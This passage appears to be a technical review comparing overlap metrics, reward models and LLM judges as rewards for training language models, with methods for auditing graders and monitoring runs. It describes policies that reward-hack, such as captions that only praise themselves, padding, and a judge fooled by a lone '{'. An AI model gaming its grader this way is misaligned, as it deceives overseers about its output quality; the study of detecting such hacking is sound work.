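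The earlier rubric for the tides prompt has the same weakness. An accurate answer of 2,000 simple words, with an example from the child's life, could get full marks, although few six-year-olds would listen to the end. A more careful judge would still give it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for length.

Training with the strong judge did less damage than training with the weak one. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical policy, given without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The rubric probably caused much of the decline that remained with the strong judge.

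After training with the strong judge, the policy's answers to HealthBench questions scored higher on the doctors' rubrics, but the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, more than the training rubrics do, but it also mainly rewards content that an answer includes. A rubric benchmark can therefore have the same flaws as the rubrics used in training.

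The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The panel's instructions were to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. These instructions may suit medicine, but they favour the original policy's shorter answers. No human readers compared the two policies, so the size of the decline depends on how much readers would mind the extra length and errors.

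Other evidence shows that the content of a rubric matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. In another study they cite, reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out lowered it much less. Gupta and Joshi compare the reversed rubric to a judge with a negative J, and the incomplete one to a judge with a small positive J.

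To remedy this, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors, padding and irrelevant material more weight in the rubric, but they didn't test it. Their evidence that the rubrics' weights made answers longer and less accurate is therefore correlational.

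## Experiments that train on both kinds of reward

Two studies each trained copies of a single policy with ROUGE-L and with an LLM judge as the reward, changing nothing else, and got opposite results. A third study compared an LLM judge with BLEU, and two others compared an overlap metric with a reward model. The policies had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Exam explanations in Italian

*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam and explain its answers. The model learned first from textbooks, then from questions with step-by-step explanations by tutors, and finally through 1,000 steps of GRPO with six rollouts per question.

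The reward was the sum of four parts. Three were the same in every run: a point for the right answer, a point for using the required tags, and a reward for writing some reasoning first. The fourth part scored the explanation, using ROUGE-L, an LLM judge or embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity reward was

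r = 4 × (similarity to the tutor's explanation − similarity to an average explanation)

The subtraction is there because all the explanations resemble one another, and the factor of 4 stretches the result to cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

Three LLM judges then compared explanations by different versions of the model, without being told which version had written which. Pappone and colleagues turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If one version is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins against that version is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

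| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None of these stages | 1467 |
| Textbooks | 1504 |
| Textbooks and tutors' explanations | 1485 |
| GRPO with an LLM judge | 1481 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with similarity | 1554 |

The ROUGE-L policy would beat the judge-trained policy in about 54% of comparisons, and the similarity policy would beat the ROUGE-L policy in about 57%. All three answered about 58% of the questions correctly, as expected, since every run rewarded correct answers. The judge-trained policy was rated about the same as the model that had learned only from textbooks and tutors, so it seems to have learned little about explaining from the judge's scores.

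The reward's description doesn't name the judge or give its scale, and the scale matters when a reward is a sum. If two parts of a reward vary independently within a group, the correlation between the total and part a is

σₐ / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)

where σ is each part's standard deviation in the group. Suppose half the rollouts answer correctly, so the point for correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. If ROUGE-L has a standard deviation of 0.02, its correlation with the total is only 0.04. A similarity reward with a standard deviation of 0.15 would have a correlation of 0.29. Some of the similarity reward's lead may therefore come from its wider range. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that parts with different ranges can influence the total unevenly.

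The paper also calls the judge-trained runs unstable because their ratings varied the most. But it describes the error bars in two ways, as the range across runs and as the range across the three evaluating judges. If the second description is right, the wide bar shows that the evaluating judges disagreed about the judge-trained policy, which isn't evidence of unstable training.

### Image captions

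Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *RubiCap*. They trained models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters to describe images in detail. Every run used GRPO with four rollouts per image, and only the reward changed. One reward was ROUGE-L against a reference caption. Another was a score from 0 to 10 by a 7-billion-parameter judge, which in one variant was also given the reference. For the last, a text-only judge of the same size checked each description against a rubric written for that image.

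GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy's captions with those the policy wrote before training. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won when people wrote the reference captions.

| Policy | ROUGE-L | Judge | Judge shown the reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 59.6% | 66.2% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| 3 billion | 54.0% | 64.0% | 7.8% | 68.6% |
| 2 billion | 52.2% | 57.2% | 9.0% | 61.6% |

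The judge without a reference beat ROUGE-L at all three sizes. It also won when GPT-4V had written the reference captions, by 0.8 points for the largest policy, 2.4 for the middle one and 8.6 for the smallest. In that setting, the smallest ROUGE-L policy won only 40.8% of comparisons, so training had made it worse. Some of these gaps are small compared with the margin of error, which is about 4 points because each test used 500 images. The paper's results for its own final configuration at 3 billion parameters also vary, from 66.4% to 69.0%.

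The two policies that won less than 10% had learned to praise themselves. On most images, they wrote that the description was "absolutely correct and complete" instead of describing the image. The judge gave these captions high scores, but GPT-4.1 did not. The same judge with the same prompt worked well for the largest policy, so a judge that is safe for one policy may not be safe for another. Self-praise scores low on ROUGE-L, and the failed 3-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 21.8 to 7.3 out of 100.

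The rubrics drew on more information than ROUGE-L did. Five strong models described each image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed what most of the descriptions mentioned but the policy's caption left out. This cost about $628 for 50,000 images. The content of the rubric mattered much more than the size of the judge. When a judge instead scored captions on four general criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate was 55.6%, barely more than with ROUGE-L. Replacing the text-only judge with a 72-billion-parameter judge that could see the image made almost no difference (68.4% instead of 68.6%).

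Huang and colleagues also tested whether caption training had damaged other skills, using nine benchmarks with questions about charts, documents, science and other subjects. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 77.6 before training. After training with the human captions as references, it averaged 69.2 with ROUGE-L, 71.3 with the judge and 76.1 with the rubric. The smallest model's average fell from 72.2 to 53.1 with ROUGE-L and to 67.0 with the judge.

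The two studies differ in task, language and judge, so it isn't clear why they disagree. The caption results deserve more weight, because the judge without a reference came out ahead in all six comparisons and the caption score was the whole reward. In the Italian study, ROUGE-L's advantage was small, and the other parts of the reward may have masked the effect of the part being tested.

### A reward model that GPT-4 preferred and people did not

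Li and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with a 3-billion-parameter reward model rather than with a prompted judge. They also tested BERTScore and their own 150-million-parameter scorer, PrefBERT. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
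| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised, on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the reward model highest of these, but people rated it second lowest. The reward model favoured long answers, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave long answers high ratings even though its instructions listed conciseness as a criterion.

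The human ratings are less reliable than they look. The raters were four of the paper's authors, although they didn't know which model had written each answer. They sampled 150 prompts, but five of the seven overall success rates (the share of answers rated 4 or 5) match a whole number of answers out of 82, so the overall figures may rest on only about 82 answers per model. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, each average has a margin of error of about 0.2, and the raters showed no clear preference between the ROUGE-L policy, the PrefBERT policy and the original model.

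PrefBERT's human ratings must also contain an error, because its overall average of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three datasets in the same table (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If the dataset ratings are right, the overall average should be about 3.5, and PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L would be about 0.2 instead of 0.05.

The annotators also ranked the answers, and the rankings put the reward model's policy much closer to the ROUGE-L policy than their ratings of 2.55 and 3.31 suggest. Li and colleagues converted the rankings to strengths that add up to 100%, including 17.1% for the ROUGE-L policy, 17.4% for PrefBERT's, 14.8% for the reward model's and 12.6% for the original model. Under the Bradley–Terry model they used, one policy's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of the two, so the ROUGE-L policy would beat the reward model's policy only 54% of the time.

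### Was the ROUGE-L signal too weak?

During training, the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for BERTScore. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal may have been too weak, which would explain why these policies wrote vague, generic answers.

This explanation is doubtful because multiplying every ROUGE-L score by ten would leave GRPO's updates unchanged. The rise in the average score over a run also doesn't show how much scores vary within a group. And a rise of 0.05 may not be small for ROUGE-L. On Reddit questions of the same kind, Krishna and colleagues found a gap of only 0.10 between the ROUGE-L score of a random answer to a different question and that of the human answer closest to another human answer.

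After training, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 fell from 38.9% to 8.8%. That drop is also too large to blame on a weak signal, which would have left the policy close to where it started.

That direction was probably towards the references. Some of these were casual Reddit answers, and others came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Supervised training on the references gave the worst results at 3 billion parameters. On three surface features, the ROUGE-L policy moved from the original model towards the supervised one.

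| Feature | Before training | ROUGE-L | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-word sequences | 4.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Answers with Markdown formatting | 28.9% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| Average length (words) | 194 | 182 | 146 |

A poor target therefore explains these results better than a weak signal does. Accidental matches in wording may have added noise, but noise alone wouldn't move all three features in the same direction as supervised training does.

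### BLEU and a reward model with better references

An overlap metric came much closer to matching a reward model when the references were better. Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained policies with BLEU, an 8-billion-parameter reward model or random numbers as the reward, using groups of eight rollouts. GPT-4.1-mini graded the policies' answers on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

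| Starting model | Before | Random rewards | BLEU | Reward model | Supervised, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

On the largest Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward raised the score by 10.3 points, and training with the reward model raised it by 11.6. Random rewards produced almost no gain, so GRPO alone can't explain the improvement. Supervised training on the same references did about as well as BLEU training, or better, when it ran for as many steps. This makes supervised training a useful baseline for BLEU training when good references are available.

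BLEU also remained competitive with the reward model on creative tasks, where a single reference should be most restrictive. On the creative part of WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. The corresponding scores were 58.4 and 61.5 for the 3-billion-parameter policy, and 66.4 and 63.3 for Llama.

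Two of the authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter policies. One judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, and the paper concludes that the two policies are equally good. These percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour. The reward model's policy won outright in 96 of the 240 verdicts. At least one annotator called a tie on 57 pairs, so the BLEU policy won outright in at most 87. The policies were close, but if either was better, it was the reward model's.

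The BLEU policy beat the reward model's policy on factual accuracy for history questions and requests for long factual answers, and matched it on questions about recent facts. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results, but doesn't check whether the claims answer the question. An answer scores well by containing enough supported claims as well as by avoiding unsupported ones. The BLEU policy's benchmark answers were longer, at 686 tokens compared with 554, so extra length may have contributed to its lead.

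Some of the policies' habits did not come from the reward. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with BLEU began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The policy trained with the reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified habits from Qwen's original training.

### Matching keywords instead of every word

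ROUGE-L gives "the" as much credit as "dam". Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, keep the longest common subsequence but apply it only to important words. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks keywords for each point from a reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds them in the rollout and computes

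content reward = (1/M) Σ LCS(reference keywords, rollout keywords) / max(number in reference, number in rollout)

The sum runs over the M key points, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. When there are several references, the sum uses the best match for each key point.

The dam sentence from earlier might have two key points: what happened ("river", "flooded", "village") and why ("dam", "broke"). The sentence that swaps the river and the village matches, in order, one of the first point's three keywords and both of the second's, so it scores (1/3 + 1)/2, or 0.67.

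| Text | True? | ROUGE-L | Content reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the river never flooded the village after the dam broke | No | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| the village flooded the river after the dam broke | No | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| after the dam broke the river flooded the village | Yes | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| when the dam failed water covered the village | Yes | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Scoring each key point separately removes the penalty for moving a clause, so the reordered true sentence now scores higher than the one with swapped nouns. But adding "never" does not lower the score, and the paraphrase still scores lowest.

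For the style reward, which covers presentation, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six short programs per reference that check features such as length, paragraphs and Markdown, with weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. The method therefore uses an LLM only before training, to work out what to reward, and scores outputs with fixed rules. Preparing 10,000 prompts, with two extra references for each, cost about $21.

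The baselines included BLEU, a reward model and a GPT-4o-mini judge that checked responses against a rubric. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks and three runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
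| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Averaged across benchmarks, the keyword method scored highest with all three models, and the rubric judge beat BLEU by 4 to 6 points. One benchmark is scored from 1 to 10 and the others as percentages, so it hardly affects the averages.

Jiang and colleagues used the smallest model to test which parts of the method mattered. Without the style reward, the average fell from 31.1 to 28.3, about the same as with the rubric judge. With one reference instead of three, it fell only to 30.7. When keywords were chosen at random after removing common words, it fell to 27.0. Choosing keywords carefully therefore accounts for about 4 points of the method's 7-point lead over BLEU.

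Keyword order was essential. When the content reward was just the share of keywords present, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include more of them, and the average fell to 17.8, below the 18.1 reached with no content reward. The order-based formula discourages this padding because each repeated keyword lengthens the rollout's list. If a rollout mentions the village four times in a row where the reference mentions it once, its score for that key point drops from 1 to 0.5.

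The fixed rules saved little time because generating the rollouts took up most of each training step. Compared with random rewards, BLEU and the keyword method each added about 0.7% to the time per step, the rubric judge added 6%, and the reward model added 8%.

### Why BLEU did well in one study and poorly in the other

Chang and colleagues found BLEU almost as good as a reward model, while Jiang and colleagues found it clearly worse. Both tested Qwen2.5-7B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with the same judge and baseline model.

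| Study | Before training | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 16.2 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8.9 | 44.1 | 53.5 |

The policy trained with BLEU scored higher in the study where BLEU seemed to do poorly. BLEU fell behind there because training with the reward model improved the policy even more. The starting scores differ between the studies, so the test conditions can't have been identical, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between the trained policies.

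Jiang and colleagues used a newer reward model, which ranked first on a standard benchmark for reward models in September 2025. Chang and colleagues used an older one, which ranked eleventh at the time. Jiang and colleagues also trained on twice as many prompts and allowed rollouts of 1,024 tokens instead of 512. Their reward model kept pushing the policy towards longer answers, which the shorter limit may have prevented in Chang and colleagues' study. If the judge in the evaluation benchmark gives long answers higher scores, a higher limit would help the policy trained with the reward model.

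The choice of prompts probably matters too. When Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU as the reward on 1,000 prompts, the average score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, compared with 34.3 before training. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random. In Chang's test, random prompts led to a score 4.6 points lower than the hardest ones did. That gap is nearly as large as the 5.7 points by which BLEU trailed the reward model in Jiang's 7-billion-parameter runs, although the two studies averaged over different sets of benchmarks.

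BLEU may work well on hard prompts because the starting model often fails on them completely. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about a table of fruit counts and mixed Korean into its answer. Word overlap easily separates such an answer from a relevant one. Once every rollout is relevant, the reward has to reflect finer differences, which BLEU measures less well. The Llama results fit this explanation, because that model had already learned to follow instructions and BLEU was the only one of these four rewards that made it worse. Li and colleagues also started from instruction-following models, and GPT-4 rated both lower after ROUGE-L training. In the caption study, however, ROUGE-L improved five of the six instruction-following models.

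References are another possible cause. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, BLEU training brought almost no improvement (34.6). Those references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write only 512 during training. The extra references in Jiang and colleagues' study were almost as long, at about 650 tokens, but their policies could write answers of that length. References by o4-mini and Claude gave 42.9 and 42.4, below the 45.3 from the original mixture of human and model answers. References that agreed better with human preferences tended to train better policies, but the correlation of 0.34 came from only five sets of references, too few to rule out chance.

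### Mixing an overlap metric with another reward

With 1,000 training prompts, the policy trained on the average of BLEU and a reward model scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. Gaps this small may be due to chance, but there is no sign that training on the average helped, even though the average agreed with human preferences more often than either BLEU or the reward model did.

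Adding ROUGE-L didn't help either. Chang and colleagues combined it with BLEU using the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high. With five references, the combination scored 41.6 and BLEU alone scored 44.2. In the Italian study, adding ROUGE-L to embedding similarity lowered the Elo rating by 12 points, equivalent to winning about 48% of comparisons instead of 50%. Both rewards measured closeness to the same tutor's explanation, so ROUGE-L added little except a preference for the tutor's exact words.

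Jiang and colleagues' average of content and style was the one combination that clearly worked. Training on content alone scored 28.3, on style alone 18.1, and on both 31.1. Each part measures something the other misses. Both run from 0 to 1, so neither dominates merely because of its scale, but one can still dominate if it varies more within a group, as the correlation formula shows.

### When LLM judges evaluate judge-trained policies

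Most of the evidence in these studies comes from LLM judges, and this tends to favour policies trained on a judge. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but one has learned to add confident headings because its training judge gave higher scores to answers that had them. If the evaluating judge does the same, that policy wins. A policy trained on ROUGE-L had no chance to learn this preference. Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the training judge's preferences, and some policies have received undeservedly high scores even from judges that weren't used to train them.

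This bias can't explain why ROUGE-L beat the judge in the Italian study, since judges did the evaluating. It could explain part of the judges' wins in the other two studies. GPT-4's high rating for 710-word answers shows how large such an error can be, although the training reward there came from a reward model.

Some results don't depend on a judge's preferences. IFEval, one of Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks, uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as a required word count. On it, the policy trained with the rubric judge beat the one trained with BLEU by 6.2 points at 3 billion parameters, 4.4 at 7 billion and 6.2 with Llama. In the caption study, training with the judge also gave better results than training with ROUGE-L on the chart, document and science benchmarks. These results make it less likely that the judges' advantage is illusory, but they don't measure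 whether people would rather read the text.

People and LLM judges sometimes agree about trained policies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The majority of four LLM judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. People called many more ties, but excluding ties, they preferred the trained policy 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judges. The annotators weren't experts and the sample was small.

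In the caption study, expert annotators preferred the 7-billion-parameter rubric policy in 70% of its comparisons with larger models, the original model and human captions. Four LLM judges had also ranked it first. But the annotators saw no captions from the ROUGE-L policy or from the policies trained on a judge's overall score. None of these five studies included a human comparison of a policy trained on an overlap metric with one trained on a prompted judge.

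| Study | Policy size | Evaluator | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | 8 billion | Three LLM judges | Elo: ROUGE-L 1507, judge 1481, similarity 1554 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2, 3 and 7 billion | GPT-4.1 | Wins against the original 7B model: ROUGE-L 59.6%, judge 66.2%, rubric 70.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5 and 3 billion | GPT-4 | 3B policy: ROUGE-L 3.37, reward model 3.99, PrefBERT 3.98 |
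| Li and colleagues | 3 billion | Four of the authors | ROUGE-L 3.31, reward model 2.55, PrefBERT 3.36 (doubtful) |
| Chang and colleagues | 3, 7 and 8 billion | GPT-4.1-mini | 7B policy: BLEU 44.6, reward model 45.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion | Two of the authors | Outright wins in 240 verdicts: BLEU at most 87, reward model 96 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3, 7 and 8 billion | GPT-4.1-mini and programs | 3B policy: BLEU 23.8, rubric judge 28.3, reward model 28.8, keywords and style 31.1 |

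## Auditing a grader before training and watching the run

A grader whose scores match people's ratings on ordinary texts may still score terrible ones highly, and a policy can learn to write those. Researchers can look for such texts before training by scoring deliberately bad answers and counting how often the policy already produces them. During training, they also need measures of quality that don't affect the reward.

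### Scoring bad texts on purpose

Once a grader has been found to agree with people, the next step is to give it texts that any reader would reject. These can be empty, off-topic, padded, copied from the prompt, or false but close to the reference. The table shows some for the tides prompt, along with the sandcastle explanation, which is a good answer. The ROUGE-L scores compare each text with the explanation that begins "The Moon pulls on the Earth".

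| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "Explain tides to a six-year-old" | 0 |
| The sandcastle explanation | 0.18 |
| "The cat sat on the mat and the dog lay in the sun" | 0.29 |
| The sandcastle explanation, then "and that is the end of the story of the sea and the moon" | 0.31 |
| The reference with "wind" in place of "Moon" | 0.96 |

The sentence about the cat outscores a good explanation of tides, and a pointless ending raises the good explanation's score from 0.18 to 0.31.

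An LLM judge needs the same test, plus texts designed to fool judges, such as an answer that only praises itself or a refusal that cites an invented rule. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave seven judges 14 kinds of worthless answer to each of 471 maths problems. One judge with 35 billion parameters accepted a lone "{" as correct for 84.7% of the problems, but no other string for more than 3.2%. A judge with half a billion parameters, built for checking answers, accepted no string for more than 0.4%. Averaging over all the worthless answers would have hidden the larger judge's one serious flaw, its acceptance of "{".

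The acceptance rate also depends on exact wording. For some strings, it differed from the average for strings of the same kind by as much as 67 percentage points. The best texts to test are therefore the policy's own outputs.

### Counting how often the policy writes them

A flaw earns rewards only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into a number they call exposure:

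exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

This is the expected number of flawed rollouts that the judge will reward in each step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 rollouts per step and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The figures below are invented.

| Flaw | Share of rollouts | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
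| Empty answer | 0.1% | 90% | 0.23 |
| Claims to have explained tides but hasn't | 2% | 60% | 3.07 |
| Only restates the question | 6% | 10% | 1.54 |

The false claim is the flaw to fix first because it has the highest exposure, even though the judge accepts empty answers most often and the policy restates the question most often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with an LLM judge as the only reward. The policy rarely produced such flaws on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. They then sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% as many as a training run produces, to measure how often each flaw appeared. They counted a flaw as exploited once the share of answers that contained it and were wrong but fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations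 in a row.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest frequency in 2. Lyu and colleagues then ran six more tests with only two flaws in the fine-tuning data, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different flaws. Exposure predicted the correct flaw in all six tests.

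Blocking one flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in an otherwise identical run. The policy exploited another flaw 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw. In six runs, a second flaw spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. An audit of the starting policy therefore needs repeating on later checkpoints.

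### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none in runs on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this, because it gives each accepted rollout a larger advantage when fewer are accepted. An accepted rollout has an advantage of 1.73 if the judge accepts two of eight, but 0.58 if it accepts six. In the experiment, the advantage of an accepted flaw was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

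A flaw also has to do better than the average rollout to spread. Lyu and colleagues tested a second score that includes this condition:

p(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of rollouts with the flaw, f is the share of those that the judge accepts, and q is the share of all rollouts that it accepts. In the invented example, if q is 20%, the false claim scores 0.020, the empty answer 0.002 and the restated question −0.015. The negative score means that training would make restated questions rarer. This score separated exploited flaws from the rest slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was correctly low for flaws on easy problems.

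Some hard prompts may be worth keeping in the training set. Chang and colleagues got their best results with BLEU as the reward by training on the prompts where the starting model did worst. The model may have the most to learn from hard prompts but also the most reward to gain by cheating on them, so they deserve the closest monitoring.

### What carries over to writing and to ROUGE-L

The reasoning behind exposure should apply to writing, but the numbers may not. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to spread, but those runs used one small policy, 256 rollouts per step and flaws planted by fine-tuning. Flaws in writing, such as padding that may grow one sentence at a time, are also harder to count than answers consisting of "{".

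Lyu and colleagues' method can be extended to ROUGE-L, which they did not test. ROUGE-L gives texts scores instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the natural equivalent is to multiply a flaw's frequency by the average advantage of the rollouts that contain it. If 10% of rollouts have padded endings and their average advantage is 0.8, the product is 0.08. A false near-copy of the reference might have an advantage of 2, but the policy isn't given the reference and may write one only once in 10,000 rollouts, which makes the product 0.0002. By this measure, padding is the greater danger, even though the near-copy looks much worse in the table of bad texts.

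### Measuring quality during the run

The most useful check to run alongside the training reward is a stronger judge whose scores aren't used for training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to separate test questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it too expensive to grade every rollout.

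| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from the held-out judge | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Step of the best score | About 240 | About 200 |
| Average held-out score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 94.8 |

The warning sign is a held-out judge's score that falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. A constant gap between the two scores proves little, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed difference in strictness can't make the scores move in opposite directions.

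A policy can also learn to fool the held-out judge, as happened with refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so people need to read some of the texts without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. A random sample of 30 texts is enough to catch a common flaw. If 10% of the policy's texts have the flaw, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If 5% have it, the chance is 79%.

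A few cheap measurements cover habits that policies have learned in other experiments. The intervals below are suggestions.

| Measure | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and its spread within groups | Every step | Reward near its maximum, or many tied groups |
| Average length | Every step | Steady movement towards the token limit |
| Repeated phrases and common openings | Every 20 steps | One phrase spreads across unrelated prompts |
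| Words copied from the prompt or source | Every 20 steps | A rise that the task doesn't call for |
| Held-out judge, on the same prompts each time | Every 20 steps | Score falls while the training reward rises |
| Blind human reading of 30 texts | Every 100 steps | Texts that don't do what the prompt asked |

If a held-out judge is too expensive, the log-probability check by Mahmoud and colleagues can indicate when a policy trained on rubrics has stopped improving.

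The test prompts and sampling settings should stay fixed, and the test texts should not come from the training rollouts. Otherwise, a change in sampling can look like a change in ability. In one maths run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when the policy always chose the most probable next token. Training had mostly made sampling less random. For writing, a useful baseline is therefore the original policy sampled at a lower temperature, which makes it favour its more probable words. If this baseline scores about as well as the trained policy, training has added little.

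### How soon exploitation starts

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with a bonus for a single feature in CHERRL, a test environment they built to study when reward hacking begins. CHERRL records the reward with and without the bonus, so they could identify the step at which the two rewards had diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. In one of the six runs with hacking, that step was 478, so a run that shows no sign of hacking after 100 steps can still develop it later.

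How fast a feature then spread seemed to depend on how easily the policy could write it. When Wang and colleagues asked the original policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the special layout. The layout was also the slowest to spread, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected that speed. Asking the policy to produce each suspected flaw is therefore an easy addition to the audit.

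Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how common that shortcut is, and looks for the step where it began to spread.

The agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs when it used its best underlying model. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the feature spread so gradually that the true starting point was unclear. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the reward hacking in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the scores didn't help. A flattering sentence may look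 harmless in a single answer but stands out when it appears in most late answers and few early ones. All six runs contained reward hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Does a stronger judge buy time?

Judge hacking may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, as researchers have proposed, or mainly on the judge. Wang's maths study compared these explanations by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer.

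In one planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge graded the smaller policy, and a 7-billion-parameter judge graded the larger one. The first judge was 6.3 times as large as its policy and the second 4.9 times, so if the gap explanation were right, the first should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its policy fooled it after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. A second planned comparison also went against the gap explanation, but across all 12 combinations, the data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

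The evidence is somewhat clearer on how badly a policy eventually fools a judge. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer new mistakes by the end, with a correlation of −0.69. A judge's size was a less reliable guide. With the smaller policy, three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers ended with scores of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. A score of 0 means the judge made no more errors than at the start, and 1 means it accepted every wrong solution.

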